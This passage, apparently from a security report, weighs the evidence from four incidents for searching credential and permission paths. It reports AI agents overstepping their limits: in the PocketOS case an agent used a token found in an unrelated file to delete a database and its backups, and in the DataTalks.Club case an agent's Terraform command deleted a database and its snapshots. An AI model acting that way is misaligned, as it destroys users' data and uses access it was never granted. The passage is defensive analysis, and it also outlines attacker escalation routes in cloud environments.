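None of the four accounts describes a path search before the incident. The conclusions about what a search would have found come from tracing a known route backwards, which makes the missing inputs look more obvious than they would have been at the time. For example, a reviewer at PocketOS would have had to find one token among all the files on a machine without knowing that it mattered.

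The cases are also known because something went wrong. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. An agent that found a token and didn't use it would not have made the news, nor would a company with an open path that nobody used. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often a tool misses a path, or how likely it is, before any search, that a company has one. One of the two agent cases involved a credential the agent found, but even if the two were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of such cases would run from about 1% to 99%.

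The sources for these incidents have their own interests. Crane was an angry customer, and Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's safety features. Microsoft and Google recommend their own security products alongside their findings. Google also withheld the victim's name and the original times, so outsiders can't easily check its account. Only the PocketOS case has detailed public accounts from both sides, and they disagree about the tokens and what happened to the backups.

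An incident report also covers only the route someone used. Deleting PocketOS's domain token would have closed that route, but another file could have held a second token with the same permissions. After an incident, the reviewer should list the whole start set again and search from every item in it.

A single case can still be enough to show that an input can matter. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may use a credential nobody gave it, however often that happens. The table lists what a search would have needed in each case.

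| Case | Starting credential | Steps | Outcome | Input the search needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 24, 2026 | A Railway token in an unrelated file | One deletion request | Database deleted and backups unavailable; Railway recovered the data by April 26 | The token and its real permissions, with volume deletion as a target |
| DataTalks.Club, February 26, 2026 | The AWS access the agent used for Terraform | One Terraform command with the wrong state file | Database and snapshots deleted; AWS restored them after about 24 hours | The agent's own permissions, with database deletion as a target |
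| Storm-0501, described in August 2025 | Administrator rights in an Active Directory domain | Synchronization server, Global Administrator account, ownership of Azure subscriptions | Data and backups deleted; some immutable storage survived | Active Directory, Entra and Azure in one graph, plus second-factor registrations and permissions to remove locks |
| GitHub to AWS, 2025 | An employee's GitHub token | GitHub service account, deployment role, new administrator role | Production servers and databases destroyed; no report of deleted backups | GitHub permissions and secrets, the federated link, and the creation of roles through CloudFormation |
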